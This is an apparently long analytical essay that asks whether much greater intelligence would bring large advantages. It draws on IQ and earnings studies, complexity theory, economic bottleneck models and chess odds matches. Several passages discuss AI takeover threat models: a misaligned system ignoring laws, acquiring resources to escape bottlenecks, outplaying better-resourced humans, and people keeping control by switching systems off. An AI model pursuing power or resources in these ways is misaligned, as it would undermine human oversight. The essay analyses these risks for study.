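Barak and Edelman are right that most leaders don't come from the very top IQ scorers. But more intelligence could still help a leader, since companies might be hiring the wrong people. Barak and Edelman anticipate this objection and answer that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely have hired smarter ones by now if it were worth it.

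That answer assumes that boards know what makes a good chief executive. Adams and colleagues estimated that noncognitive ability has a 58% weight in who gets the job, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. By their estimates, an extra centimetre of height helps a candidate about as much as 0.91 IQ points. Height may go along with something else that companies need, but a selection process that gives it this much weight is not a very reliable guide to what makes companies succeed.

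To test whether companies do better under more intelligent executives, Adams and colleagues followed executives who moved from one firm to another. The three traits explained only about 2 or 3% of the differences these executives made to company policies and performance. Higher cognitive ability went with slightly lower operating returns, possibly because struggling firms look for abler people.

This gives some support to the surplus claim, but if the ablest executives move to the largest companies and are paid accordingly, their talent will show up in company size and pay, and not necessarily in returns. Company size and pay both rise with ability in nearly a straight line. Adams and colleagues split the highest scorers into groups of about 1% of the population each and found no point at which more intelligence stops raising a chief executive's pay. But the three traits together account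 for only about 9% of the variation in chief executives' pay, so an executive's test results are a poor guide to what he earns.

### Do the highest earners score lower?

Income data cover a larger group of successful people. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) matched Swedish men's army test scores to their later wages. According to Big Think, the sample was 59,387 men who took the test in 1971–1977 or 1980–1999. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it stayed level at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income.

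They found a similar but weaker levelling-off for occupational prestige. Linköping University (2023), the lead researcher's university, adds that differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to ability. The researchers suspect that other factors matter more at the top. "Luck probably plays a major role here", according to the University of Amsterdam (2023), along with the social environment a person was born into. It also warns that the study covered only men in Sweden and only cognitive skills.

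In *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), the economist Terviö looked for the same plateau in Finland, where the army also tests most young men. He had test scores for 336,000 men and their complete earnings between the ages of 35 and 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves look very similar below the top tenth of earners, but in the top tenth the Swedish curve flattens while the Finnish one gets steeper. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% had scored in the highest of the test's nine bands. In Sweden, the share of men from the highest band falls steeply among the top few percent of earners.

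Terviö could not explain the difference. He suggests that the countries may separate wages from capital income differently, which would matter most for the rich, or that future high earners in Sweden may not have tried very hard on the test. He calls the note "very preliminary", but a later peer-reviewed paper, *Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024), added Norway, with over 350,000 men from each country. The top 1% of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored only half a standard deviation above the bottom 1% (quoted in Cowen, 2024, *IQ matters more at the very top*).

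Sweden looks like the exception among the three countries. But the disagreement matters less to the surplus claim than it might seem, because even in Finland, the top 1% of earners average only about the 80th percentile of cognitive ability. The typical top earner there is clever but not extraordinary, much like the typical Swedish chief executive.

More importantly, the surplus claim is about what happens as intelligence rises, so testing it requires sorting people by score and comparing how well each group did. Keuschnigg and colleagues instead sort men by income and compare each group's scores. Barak and Edelman similarly start from leaders and ask about their IQs.

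Terviö also sorted the Finnish men by score, and found that average earnings rise all the way up, somewhat faster near the top. Men in the top 1% of scorers had wages in the country's top 1% in 11% of the years he studied. That is far above the 1% for all workers, though men of that age would exceed 1% whatever their scores.

### Is there a score above which more doesn't help?

The threshold hypothesis is that intelligence stops bringing benefits beyond a certain IQ. In *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?*, the psychologist Warne (2025) lists several proposals for where the threshold lies and rejects them all. The writer Malcolm Gladwell put it at 120, which about one person in eleven reaches. Another proposal is 150, and one author suggested that an IQ of around 170 could harm a person's social life. Warne is chief scientist at a company that sells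 IQ tests, so he has an interest in the answer, but he bases his conclusion on other people's published research.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the broadest test of the hypothesis. It combined four long-running studies of representative groups in the United States and Britain, with 48,558 participants, and compared ability in youth with later education, work, health and social life. For most outcomes, results either improved roughly linearly with ability or were barely related to it. Ability explained between 0.2% and about 26% of the differences between people, depending on the outcome. Accounting for the thresholds the paper did find improved predictions by less than one percentage point, and those thresholds did not reappear in the other samples.

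This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, since a sample of that size should include about 4,400 people who score higher. It is much weaker evidence about extreme scores, because on a bell curve only about 65 participants would have an IQ above 145, spread over four studies.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) fills some of this gap. It follows more than 2,300 people who scored in the top 1% when they were young. Warne reports a comparison of the group's top and bottom quarters. If IQ follows a bell curve, these quarters average roughly 147 and 136, both far above any threshold at 120.

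| Outcome | Odds for the top quarter, as a multiple of the bottom quarter's |
|---|---|
| Publishing literary or scholarly work | 4.55 to 4.97 |
| Earning a doctorate | 3.56 |
| Holding a patent | 3.01 |
| Having an income in the top 5% | 2.31 |

These are ratios of odds, which look larger than ratios of chances when an outcome is common. Multiplying the odds by 3.56, for example, would only double a 30% chance of a doctorate to 60%. But the pattern continues at higher IQs, with over half of the participants at about 156 earning doctorates, compared with 30% of those at 139. Another study that Warne cites found a smaller gap. Among teenagers in the top 1%, the brightest quarter earned doctorates at 1.52 times the rate of the least bright quarter.

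Some of this may not be due to intelligence itself. A child who gets a very high test score may also get better teachers and more encouragement. Doctorates are a slightly circular measure of success, because universities admit people partly based on similar tests. The patents and publications are harder to explain this way. At least in research and invention, more intelligence seems to keep helping well into the top 1%.

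### Why research rewards intelligence more than office does

The SMPY figures also suggest how the two sets of studies can both be right. The top quarter's advantage is smallest for income, larger for patents and largest for publications. Similarly, Terviö cites research by Aghion and colleagues on Finnish data, in which about 7% of the men with the highest score on a visual reasoning test had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

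Part of the reason is that a mathematical proof is valid whoever wrote it, and the first person to see how a machine could work can patent it without being popular. But a chief executive needs other people to choose him, and each company has only one such job. In the data of Adams and colleagues, over 60,000 men had a better combination of ability, personality and height than the median large-company chief executive. About 18,000 of them had gone into management, more than a hundred for every large-company chief executive. Adams and colleagues suggest that the right work experience, early connections or a lucky internship may explain who became chief executive.

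How hard the problem is probably matters too. If a problem is just too hard for every living mathematician, as in Grace's example, someone slightly better may be the only person to solve it. Running a company involves making many decisions that a reasonably clever person can understand, and getting other people to carry them out. It rarely involves a single problem as hard as the one in Grace's example.

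The surplus claim is therefore more plausible for gaining office than for making discoveries. This helps a sceptic only if discoveries bring little power by themselves. Bostrom's version of the capability-gap argument depends on new technology, and a system can invent a weapon without holding political office.

### Why leaders would have moderate IQs even if every point helped

There is also a statistical reason to expect the cleverest people to be rare among leaders. Suppose a population of one million has 1,000 leadership posts, and that they go to the people with the highest leadership score:

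leadership score = 0.3 × IQ + 0.95 × everything else

"Everything else" includes charisma, stamina, family connections and luck. Both parts are in standard deviations from the mean, follow a bell curve and have nothing to do with each other. (The weights keep the standard deviation of the total at about 1.) In this imaginary population, every additional IQ point raises the score by the same amount, at 140 just as much as at 100. The posts would then go to these people:

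| IQ | People | Leaders | Leaders per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 500,000 | 146 | 3 |
| 100–115 | 341,000 | 350 | 10 |
| 115–130 | 136,000 | 354 | 26 |
| 130–145 | 21,400 | 132 | 62 |
| Over 145 | 1,350 | 19 | 139 |

The average leader has an IQ of 115, almost the same as the average for the Swedish executives. But the chance of being a leader keeps rising with IQ, and someone above 145 is nearly fifty times as likely to be one as someone below 100.

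The average stays moderate because most people who are outstanding in "everything else" have fairly ordinary IQs. Very few people are exceptional in several ways at once. Gignac (2025), in *The Number of ‘Exceptional’ People*, estimates that fewer than 85 people in a million are exceptional across key traits, whereas about 23,000 in a million have an IQ above 130.

The table also shows why counting clever leaders is misleading. People with an IQ above 145 hold only 19 of the 1,000 posts because there are only 1,350 of them, not because such a high score is useless. For the average leader to reach 145, the weight on IQ would have to be about 0.9 instead of 0.3, so that IQ accounted for about four-fifths of the differences in leadership score. Barak and Edelman's test therefore rules out the idea that intelligence is nearly all that matters in a leader, but not the idea that more of it always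 helps.

The example also doesn't prove that every IQ point helps real leaders. With other weights, leaders could average about 115 even in a population where IQ stops mattering at 120. Because both cases can produce the same average, studies that sort people by score are more informative.

### A flat curve in IQ may not be flat in ability

IQ is a ranking, which complicates even studies that sort people by score. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points, but the difference in what people can do might be much smaller or much larger for the second step.

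Suppose four people with IQs of 100, 115, 130 and 145 can solve 50, 60, 64 and 65 problems an hour, and each earns €1,000 a year for every problem they can solve in an hour. Income rises by €10,000 between IQs of 100 and 115, but by only €1,000 between 130 and 145. A graph of income against IQ would therefore flatten out, even though each additional problem is worth as much as the one before. The two cleverest people earn about the same because they are about equally able, and a machine that solved 130 problems an hour would earn about twice as much as either.

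It would also be a mistake to infer constant returns from a straight line. If the four people solve 10, 20, 40 and 80 problems and earn €50,000, €60,000, €70,000 and €80,000, income rises in a straight line with IQ. But each additional problem adds €1,000 of income at the bottom of this range and only €250 at the top, so the returns to ability fall quickly. The straight lines that Brown and colleagues found are therefore compatible with diminishing returns, just as the Swedish plateau is compatible with constant ones.

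The tests also distinguish poorly between people at the top of the range. The Swedish army reports results in nine bands, and the highest begins at an IQ of about 126, so a man at 130 and a man at 160 get the same result. This probably doesn't cause the Swedish plateau, because Terviö found that finer scores made little difference to the Finnish curve. But studies using the nine bands provide very little evidence about exceptionally intelligent people.

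### Beyond the human range

About one person in 31,500 has an IQ of 160 or more, which is 10,300 people in the United States by Warne's estimate. The studies therefore cover a range of about four standard deviations above the mean, with very few people in the upper half of it. A superintelligence would by definition be far outside that range, and the relationship between intelligence and outcomes could take any shape there, even if it is straight or flat within the range.

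The imaginary leadership contest shows why extrapolation is unreliable. A candidate who is exactly average in everything else would need an IQ of about 255 to win a post on intelligence alone. That number is not credible, because IQ has no clear meaning so far up the scale and the weight of 0.3 might not hold there. Applying the Swedish plateau to superhuman systems relies on the same kind of extrapolation.

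Differences in IQ among people can at best show the value of better thinking, not what an AI system would gain from running faster or being copied. High intelligence and great charisma rarely occur together in people because each is rare and one doesn't guarantee the other, but a developer could train an AI system for both. The main reason leaders have only a moderate average IQ would then not apply to it. On the other hand, everyone in these studies could hold a job and own things, which people could prevent an AI system from doing, so the data can't show how much intelligence would help without those rights.

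Barak and Edelman give a reason to expect nothing dramatic outside the human range. Very simple computing systems can do only certain kinds of calculation. Beyond a certain level of complexity, a system becomes universal, meaning it can compute anything that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. After that, its total resources limit what it can do, rather than the complexity of its parts. They think humanity passed a similar point when it developed language, and that individual intelligence has not held it back since. Like Grace, they attribute later progress to accumulated knowledge. They see no good reason to expect a second jump of this kind.

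The comparison may be right about what people can eventually work out together. But universality doesn't determine how long a calculation takes, and speed can decide who wins a contest. A person with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand, but in a timed game they would run out of time before making the first move.

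## When more intelligence stops paying

IQ scores give out long before superhuman intelligence begins, so people who expect it to add little need a more general argument. The usual one is that intelligence has diminishing returns. They use that phrase for at least three different claims:

- People already reason about as well as anything can, so no system could be much more intelligent than they are. This would be a ceiling on intelligence itself.
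- A system could reason much better than people, but problems get harder so quickly that it would solve only slightly bigger ones. Here the obstacle is computational hardness.
- A better reasoner would solve the problems, but the result also depends on something scarce, such as laboratory time or permission. Here the obstacle is a bottleneck.

Evidence for one of these three isn't evidence for the others. For example, a laboratory can run short of equipment whether or not its staff are near the limit of possible intelligence. All three also concern how much a reasoner gets done, not whether it would beat an opponent.

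### Are the cleverest people already near the ceiling?

Chollet compares intelligence to a ball that can only get so round. In posts that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet grants that individual people have not quite reached the limit, and that machines will have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can get most of these from tools. On this view, a clever person with a good computer would be nearly a match for a superintelligence.

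Towell objects that a notebook stores facts without combining them. Someone can write down 500 variables and look up any one of them, but can still think about only about seven at a time. They can't see a pattern that appears only in all 500 together. His example is protein folding, where the parts of a molecule all affect one another. Biologists worked on it for decades with supercomputers before the AI system AlphaFold learned to predict proteins' shapes.

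AlphaFold is a good example, though less clear-cut than Towell suggests. It learned from many protein structures that laboratories had worked out one by one, so its success is partly due to the data. Chollet could also reply that AlphaFold is one of the tools people use.

The political blogger Curtis Yarvin makes a bolder claim in Gray Mirror's *The diminishing returns of intelligence*: even an infinite intelligence wouldn't be useful enough to be dangerous, though he concedes it would be much more useful than the smartest people alive. He describes intelligence as a way of finding patterns, and thinks that very smart people, with a whole technological culture behind them, have left relatively few to find. He suggests that people who study AI risk needn't bother.

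Yarvin gives two main examples. If nobody has ever seen the Emperor of China's nose, even the cleverest AI will estimate its length less accurately than the emperor's doctor could with calipers. And an AI trying to get something from a system administrator can only send him messages that he would take seriously. The AI lacks data in the first example and a receptive listener in the second. It would lack them even if it were a thousand times as intelligent as any person, so neither example has much to do with a ceiling.

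His claim that few patterns are left is easier to test, and several examples weaken it. Yarvin doubts that greater intelligence would help much in finding servers that an attacker could take over with a single web request. A reader answered with Log4Shell, a flaw that went unnoticed for years in open-source code on millions of machines. People had studied chess for centuries before programs surpassed the best players. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that by 2018 a person working with a chess or Go program no longer played better than the program alone. That counts against Chollet's view that tools make up the difference. In mathematics, Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

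So people were well short of the best possible performance in all these fields, and nobody could have measured the gap beforehand. The world's best chess player in 1980 could not have known how much better it was possible to play. Our inability to imagine better reasoning in some field is therefore weak evidence that none is possible.

Some tasks, however, have a low ceiling. Any child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Smith suspects that much everyday judgement is similar. He writes that talking to Tao about mathematics is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to have lunch. AI may never choose restaurants much better than thoughtful people do. The surplus claim follows only if the tasks that bring power also have a low ceiling, and finding security flaws evidently doesn't have one.

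### Do hard problems stop a better reasoner?

Suppose a delivery driver wants the shortest round trip through a number of towns. With 10 towns there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 61 million billion. Computer scientists call this the travelling salesman problem and class it as NP-hard, which means, roughly, that nobody knows a method that solves every case exactly without the work becoming unmanageable as the number of towns grows.

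The technologist Ramez Naam uses this kind of hardness to argue against a sudden leap in AI. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Designing minds might be similarly hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence wanted, Naam writes, a system twice as intelligent as its makers could design a new one only 70% as intelligent as itself. (Twice the ability produces a result √2, or about 1.41, times as good, and 1.41 is about 70% of 2.) Gwern points out that this can't be literally right, because the system could match its own intelligence by copying itself.

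The underlying idea applies to far more than the design of minds. Gwern fills in the missing steps and arrives at this argument:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. So the best agent solves only slightly larger tasks than the others do.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly larger reward.
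5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would make little difference in the long run.
7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. Therefore AI will make little difference in the long run.

This argument is partly right. If every additional town doubled the work, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more towns, because 2^10 is 1,024, and one a million times as fast could handle about twenty more. If everything worth doing were like that, enormous intelligence would help very little.

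Gwern agrees that the conclusion follows from the premises, but thinks the first five are each questionable or false. The claim that most tasks are hard is doubtful because proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Typical cases are often much easier, and a nearly perfect answer is usually good enough. Researchers have solved travelling salesman problems with up to 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world whose length was within 0.0474% of the best possible, and closing a gap that small would be worth little to a haulage company.

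An agent can also swap a hard problem for an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees badly does fine once somebody has painted lines on the floor. Gwern's most worrying example comes from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. Breaking a good cipher by calculation may well be hopeless. The agency instead intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, tapped cables, and used legal orders to obtain keys, all of which could expose secrets even when the ciphers were sound.

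Gwern disputes the third premise, arguing that hardness theory by design leaves out what programmers call constant factors, such as how fast a machine carries out each step. The work can grow just as steeply for two agents while one of them, with better code and specialized chips, is thousands of times as fast. That agent can also get more computers. How much this helps depends on the problem. A thousandfold advantage allows only ten more towns if each town doubles the work, but it allows a problem 32 times as large if the work grows with the square of the size. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots bent on defeating humanity would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not the ability to solve hard problems in general.

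The fourth premise, about rewards, fails wherever a small advantage brings a large reward. A horse that wins by a fraction of a second still wins the race. A shipping company whose profit is a few percent of its revenue gains a great deal from planning its routes 1 or 2% better. Gwern also compares species. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse but doesn't seem eleven times as clever. People have 113 times as many as a cat, so each neuron presumably added less than the one before, yet people have remade the planet. This example is weaker than the others because elephants have three times as many neurons as people and, as Grace argues, much of what people achieved came from accumulated culture.

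The fifth premise doesn't account for how advantages accumulate. Gwern mentions an investor with an edge of 1% a year, which is worth billions on a large enough fortune. But compounding can be slow. An investor who outgrows a rival by 1% a year needs about 70 years to double their wealth relative to the rival's, which gives the rival time to respond. Small advantages are more dangerous when they compound over many decisions made in quick succession.

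The seventh premise ignores numbers. A million systems that are each no better than a person could still change a great deal.

Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither people nor AI systems are omnipotent. This seems right, but the failure of the hardness argument doesn't show that the returns to intelligence are high. As Gwern says, finding out whether they are would take a much more detailed analysis of how better algorithms improve performance on particular tasks, and how that performance leads to money or military strength.

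### What intelligence can't replace

An air force needs planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots doesn't help once it has run out of planes. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* to explain what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He suggests asking how much being smarter would help with any given task, and over what period. The answer depends on which input is scarce.

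Amodei lists five things that could hold back even a very intelligent system. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and experiments often have to be done one after another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Human laws and habits change slowly. And physical laws limit things like the density of computer chips.

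He thinks these limits would hold back an intelligent system at first, but that it would gradually find ways around many of them. It might invent a test-tube experiment that replaces one on live animals, or help build the larger accelerator that the physicists need. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still gives the limits too much weight, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid a given bottleneck. But that uncertainty is also a reason to hesitate before assuming that such a way exists.

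Amodei expects the returns to intelligence to be high in biology. He claims that major discoveries, such as new methods of gene editing, could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. A tiny number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also seem to have come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes in general.

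The argument is reasonable, but hindsight makes it look stronger than it is. Bacteria have thousands of curious features, and in 1990 nobody knew which one would be worth billions. Scientists who have made one great discovery also get better laboratories and more money, which would help them make another. Amodei also has a financial interest in the argument because he runs a company that sells AI.

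In Noahpinion, Smith describes a bottleneck that AI might ease without reasoning any better than people. The German company Zeiss makes extraordinarily smooth mirrors for chipmaking machines, and he says nobody there could write down how. The knowledge consists of many small tricks spread among the employees. If a factory recorded everything its workers did, an AI system might pick out the tricks that matter and suggest improvements, because it can take in so much data. So far this is speculation, but some bottlenecks that seem permanent may depend on what people can write down or remember.

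Amodei's fourth limit, the one set by people, matters most for the question of goals. He notes that an aligned system wouldn't want to break laws or harm anyone to get results faster. A misaligned one might not care. A company with a new medicine has to wait for clinical trials, but someone making a poison does not. Rules therefore slow down AI's benefits more than its dangers. Even a system that ignored the rules would have to wait for cells to grow and would need whatever only people can give it.

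### When is there a limit?

How much a bottleneck matters depends on whether one input can stand in for the other. Let *I* be intelligence and *X* be some other input, such as laboratory space. If they can't easily replace each other, output might be:

output = 2 / (1/*I* + 1/*X*)

If they can replace each other fairly well, it might be:

output = (0.5√*I* + 0.5√*X*)²

The table holds laboratory space at 1 and raises only intelligence.

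| Intelligence | Output if the inputs are hard to swap | Output if they are easy to swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 266 |

Returns diminish in both columns, since each additional unit of intelligence adds less than the one before. In the middle column, the additions shrink towards nothing and output never passes 2. In the right-hand column, each additional unit adds at least a quarter, so output has no limit. Evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns is therefore not enough to show that its output has a limit.

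Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how readily one input replaces another. It is 0.5 in the middle column and 2 in the right column. When the elasticity is below 1, adding more of just one input can raise output only up to a limit.

Even then, the limit depends on the other input. For a system with an intelligence of 10 in the middle column, becoming infinitely intelligent would add only 0.18 to its output, while a second laboratory would add about 1.5. So a bottleneck limits what intelligence can do by itself, but it also gives an intelligent system a reason to acquire more resources.

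In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply this kind of model to the whole economy. They divide work into physical work and intelligence work, which can be done remotely. If one can't easily replace the other, the returns to AI level off however fast it improves. For example, better teaching materials help only up to a point, because a teacher still has to use them in a classroom, and no recipe has ever dramatically increased how much people enjoy food. If the two are easy to swap, growth can continue without limit. Kording and Marinescu think this explains much of the disagreement between economists and AI experts, who in effect make different assumptions about how easily intelligence can replace physical work.

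They don't settle which elasticity is right. Their main scenario uses an estimate for labour and capital in manufacturing, which may not hold for AI. They cite the Swedish earnings plateau as evidence that the returns to human intelligence level off, but that plateau comes from sorting men by income rather than by ability.

### More code, but not much more software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI does a large share of one stage and much less of the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, when the tools were less widespread.

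The first generation of tools completed lines of code as the developer typed, the second carried out tasks while the developer watched, and the third works on its own for long periods. Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity in commits, the bundles of changes that developers save with a short description. Developers who used the first generation made 40% more commits. Adding the supervised agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding the independent ones brought it to 180%.

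But the same developers worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases (packaged versions that other people can use). The contrast is even greater for the supervised agents alone, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Someone still has to check the code, fit it together and decide that it is ready.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what comes out of one stage and the human effort at the next. Their model gives a formula for what would happen if AI made the earlier stage infinitely productive while people's effort at the next stage stayed the same:

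greatest possible gain = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The elasticity is σ, and θ is the percentage by which the later stage's output rises when the earlier stage delivers 1% more. If θ is one half, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a greatest gain of 2, which is the limit in the middle column of the table. An elasticity of 0.25 gives 1.26, so unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

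Much of the additional software also seems to go unused. The number of new apps clearly rose from mid-2025 in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, but the data don't show which explanation is right.

The study did not assign the tools at random, although it used developers who adopted other kinds of coding tool as a check on its method. It measures quality only indirectly and excludes software that companies write for their own use. A 30% increase in releases is still a large effect for tools that are only a few years old.

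For the surplus claim, the more important limitation is that people were checking the AI's work. In the model, the cap exists because human effort at the later stages stays fixed. If AI took over those stages completely, the cap would disappear. The study is good evidence that smarter tools bring limited gains while people remain in charge of the process. It also suggests why a company might be tempted to remove the reviewers, since their fixed effort limits the gains.

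### Why a small lead can win nearly every time

Some rewards depend on being better than someone else. The Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players, has a formula for this. A player with rating *R* who faces an opponent with rating *Q* has an expected score of:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((*Q* − *R*)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equal players expect 0.5 each, and every 400 points of advantage multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten. With a gap of 706 points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.98.

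Gwern uses the formula to show how small advantages add up. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever, peaked at a rating of about 2882. The chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, which gives it an expected score of 0.94 in a single game against him. Gwern calculates that it would have about a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. The calculation treats the games as independent and ignores draws, and programs earn their ratings largely against other programs, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the stronger side clearly does better over a match than in a single game.

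This is why a more intelligent system can still be almost certain to win despite diminishing returns. In the middle column of the table, a system with an intelligence of 10 produces 1.82 and one with an intelligence of 100 produces 1.98, which is 9% more and a difference a customer might not notice. Suppose the two systems compete and whichever produces more takes everything. The more intelligent system wins about 99% of the time if luck typically moves each system's output by 0.05 in either direction, but only 59% of the time if luck typically moves it by 0.5.

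(The "typical" movement here is a standard deviation, and the luck follows a bell curve.) So the result of a contest depends on how large the remaining lead is compared with luck. Diminishing returns shrink the lead, but in a game with very little luck a small lead may be enough.

### Can skill make up for a missing rook?

A system that tried to take power from people would probably start with far fewer resources than they have. Chess players can test how much skill makes up for a shortage of resources by having the stronger side start with a piece missing, which they call playing at odds. Most of the recent evidence concerns Leela, a free chess program with versions adapted to playing at odds.

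A knight is one of the less valuable chess pieces, but for a long time no program could start without one and reliably beat a grandmaster in a game of reasonable length. Komodo Dragon won three games, drew eight and lost ten in three such matches against grandmasters, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). A version of Leela trained for these games then won 14 of 18 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Both programs were already far stronger than any person, so additional skill still improved results well beyond the human level.

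Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* covers three matches between the chess program Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) adds results against other top grandmasters, and against strong amateurs and masters who had an hour and a half each. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers the hardest test, in which Leela started without its queen and its opponents started without only a knight.

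| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time per player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| Knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
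| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Queen for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Xiong was the only player to win the $300 prize for a positive score over 30 games in the queen challenge. Several other grandmasters and nine international masters (the rank below) had failed at the same speed or faster.

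Leela mostly won by keeping the position complicated and gradually reducing its disadvantage until its opponent made a serious mistake. In Jerusalem, nobody who started a rook up beat it with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some players lost with an accuracy above 90%. Even the players who beat it after it had given up its queen needed more than 70 moves on average. Leela's skill could make up for the missing material only if the game lasted long enough for its opponent to make mistakes.

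More time to think helps the weaker side a great deal. The Leela Chess Zero team estimates that people play about 600 rating points better against its rook-odds program in a slow game than in a very fast one. In slow games, it estimates that a player rated about 2400, the level of an international master, would break even when the program starts without a rook. When the program starts without a knight, the break-even rating is about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster. So with enough time, the best human players could probably beat the program from a rook up. These are the team's own estimates, based on a fairly small number of games.

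The results refute the idea that an advantage in resources always beats an advantage in skill. Greater skill made up for the loss of about a rook against the world's best players when they had three minutes, and probably for less when they had an hour and a half.

### Where chess misleads

Better reasoning is unusually useful in chess because both players see the whole board, nobody has to wait for a delivery or an experiment, and luck plays almost no part. The bottlenecks on Amodei's list hardly apply, except that the opponent takes time to move.

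Leela's odds versions had also practiced over more than a million games by December 2025. An AI system planning to seize power couldn't get that much practice in the real world, and it might not get another try after its first failure. Leela's human opponents learned from experience too. Xiong lost more games than he won on his first day but came out ahead in the end.

The people in these games had no help, and the organizers would have refused the prize to anyone they suspected of using a chess program. Grace points out that outside chess, people would have AI tools of their own. A person with an extra rook and a program as strong as Leela would almost certainly win.

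The prize rules also made the queen challenge harder than a struggle for survival might be. Players could get a draw fairly easily, because the program would usually accept one while it was far behind. They took risks because draws alone wouldn't win them the $300. People trying to keep control of AI may not need to win, because a long series of draws would be enough if they can still switch the system off at the end of each day.

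In one respect, though, chess makes the weaker side look safer than it would be. A player who starts without a rook can get another major piece only by moving a pawn to the far end of the board, against an opponent who knows exactly what the player is trying to do. An AI system can earn money even if it starts with none, and people may be glad to pay it.

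## What thinking alone cannot find out

Chess players can see the whole board, but most people who make plans lack some of the facts they need, and thinking more doesn't always supply them. This limit is one of Ball's main reasons for expecting an AI takeover to fail. Some of the missing facts are about future events that nobody can calculate. Others are in places where nobody has looked, or are known only to workers who have never written down what they do.

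Gaps like these leave irreducible error, the part of a prediction's error that no reasoner could remove with the information available. If people's predictions are already close to that limit in the fields that bring power, the surplus claim is right about those fields.

### How much further ahead could a better forecaster see?

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow into large ones. The atmosphere is the usual example. Weather forecasts become random about 15 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Suppose a forecast starts with an error of *e*, the error doubles every *T* days, and the forecast is worthless once the error reaches *L*. Then it stays useful for:

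useful days = *T* × log₂(*L*/*e*)

If errors double every two days and the forecast becomes worthless when its error is 100 times the original one, that takes 6.6 doublings, or about 13 days. Now suppose somebody makes the measurements a thousand times as accurate. Because 2^10 is 1,024, the error needs about ten more doublings to reach the same size, so the forecast lasts 33 days instead of 13. Another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20 days. (The two-day doubling time is an illustration. In the real atmosphere small disturbances tend to grow faster than large ones, so the gain would probably be smaller.)

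A better thinker can't avoid this limit. It might estimate today's weather more accurately from the same instruments, or use a better model of the atmosphere, but each time it halves the starting error, it extends the forecast by only two days.

An extra 20 days of forecast could still be valuable, even though chaos makes long forecasts very hard for everybody. If every grain trader and navy can forecast the weather 13 days ahead, someone who can forecast it 33 days ahead could make a fortune or choose the best date for a landing.

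### Ball's dry planet

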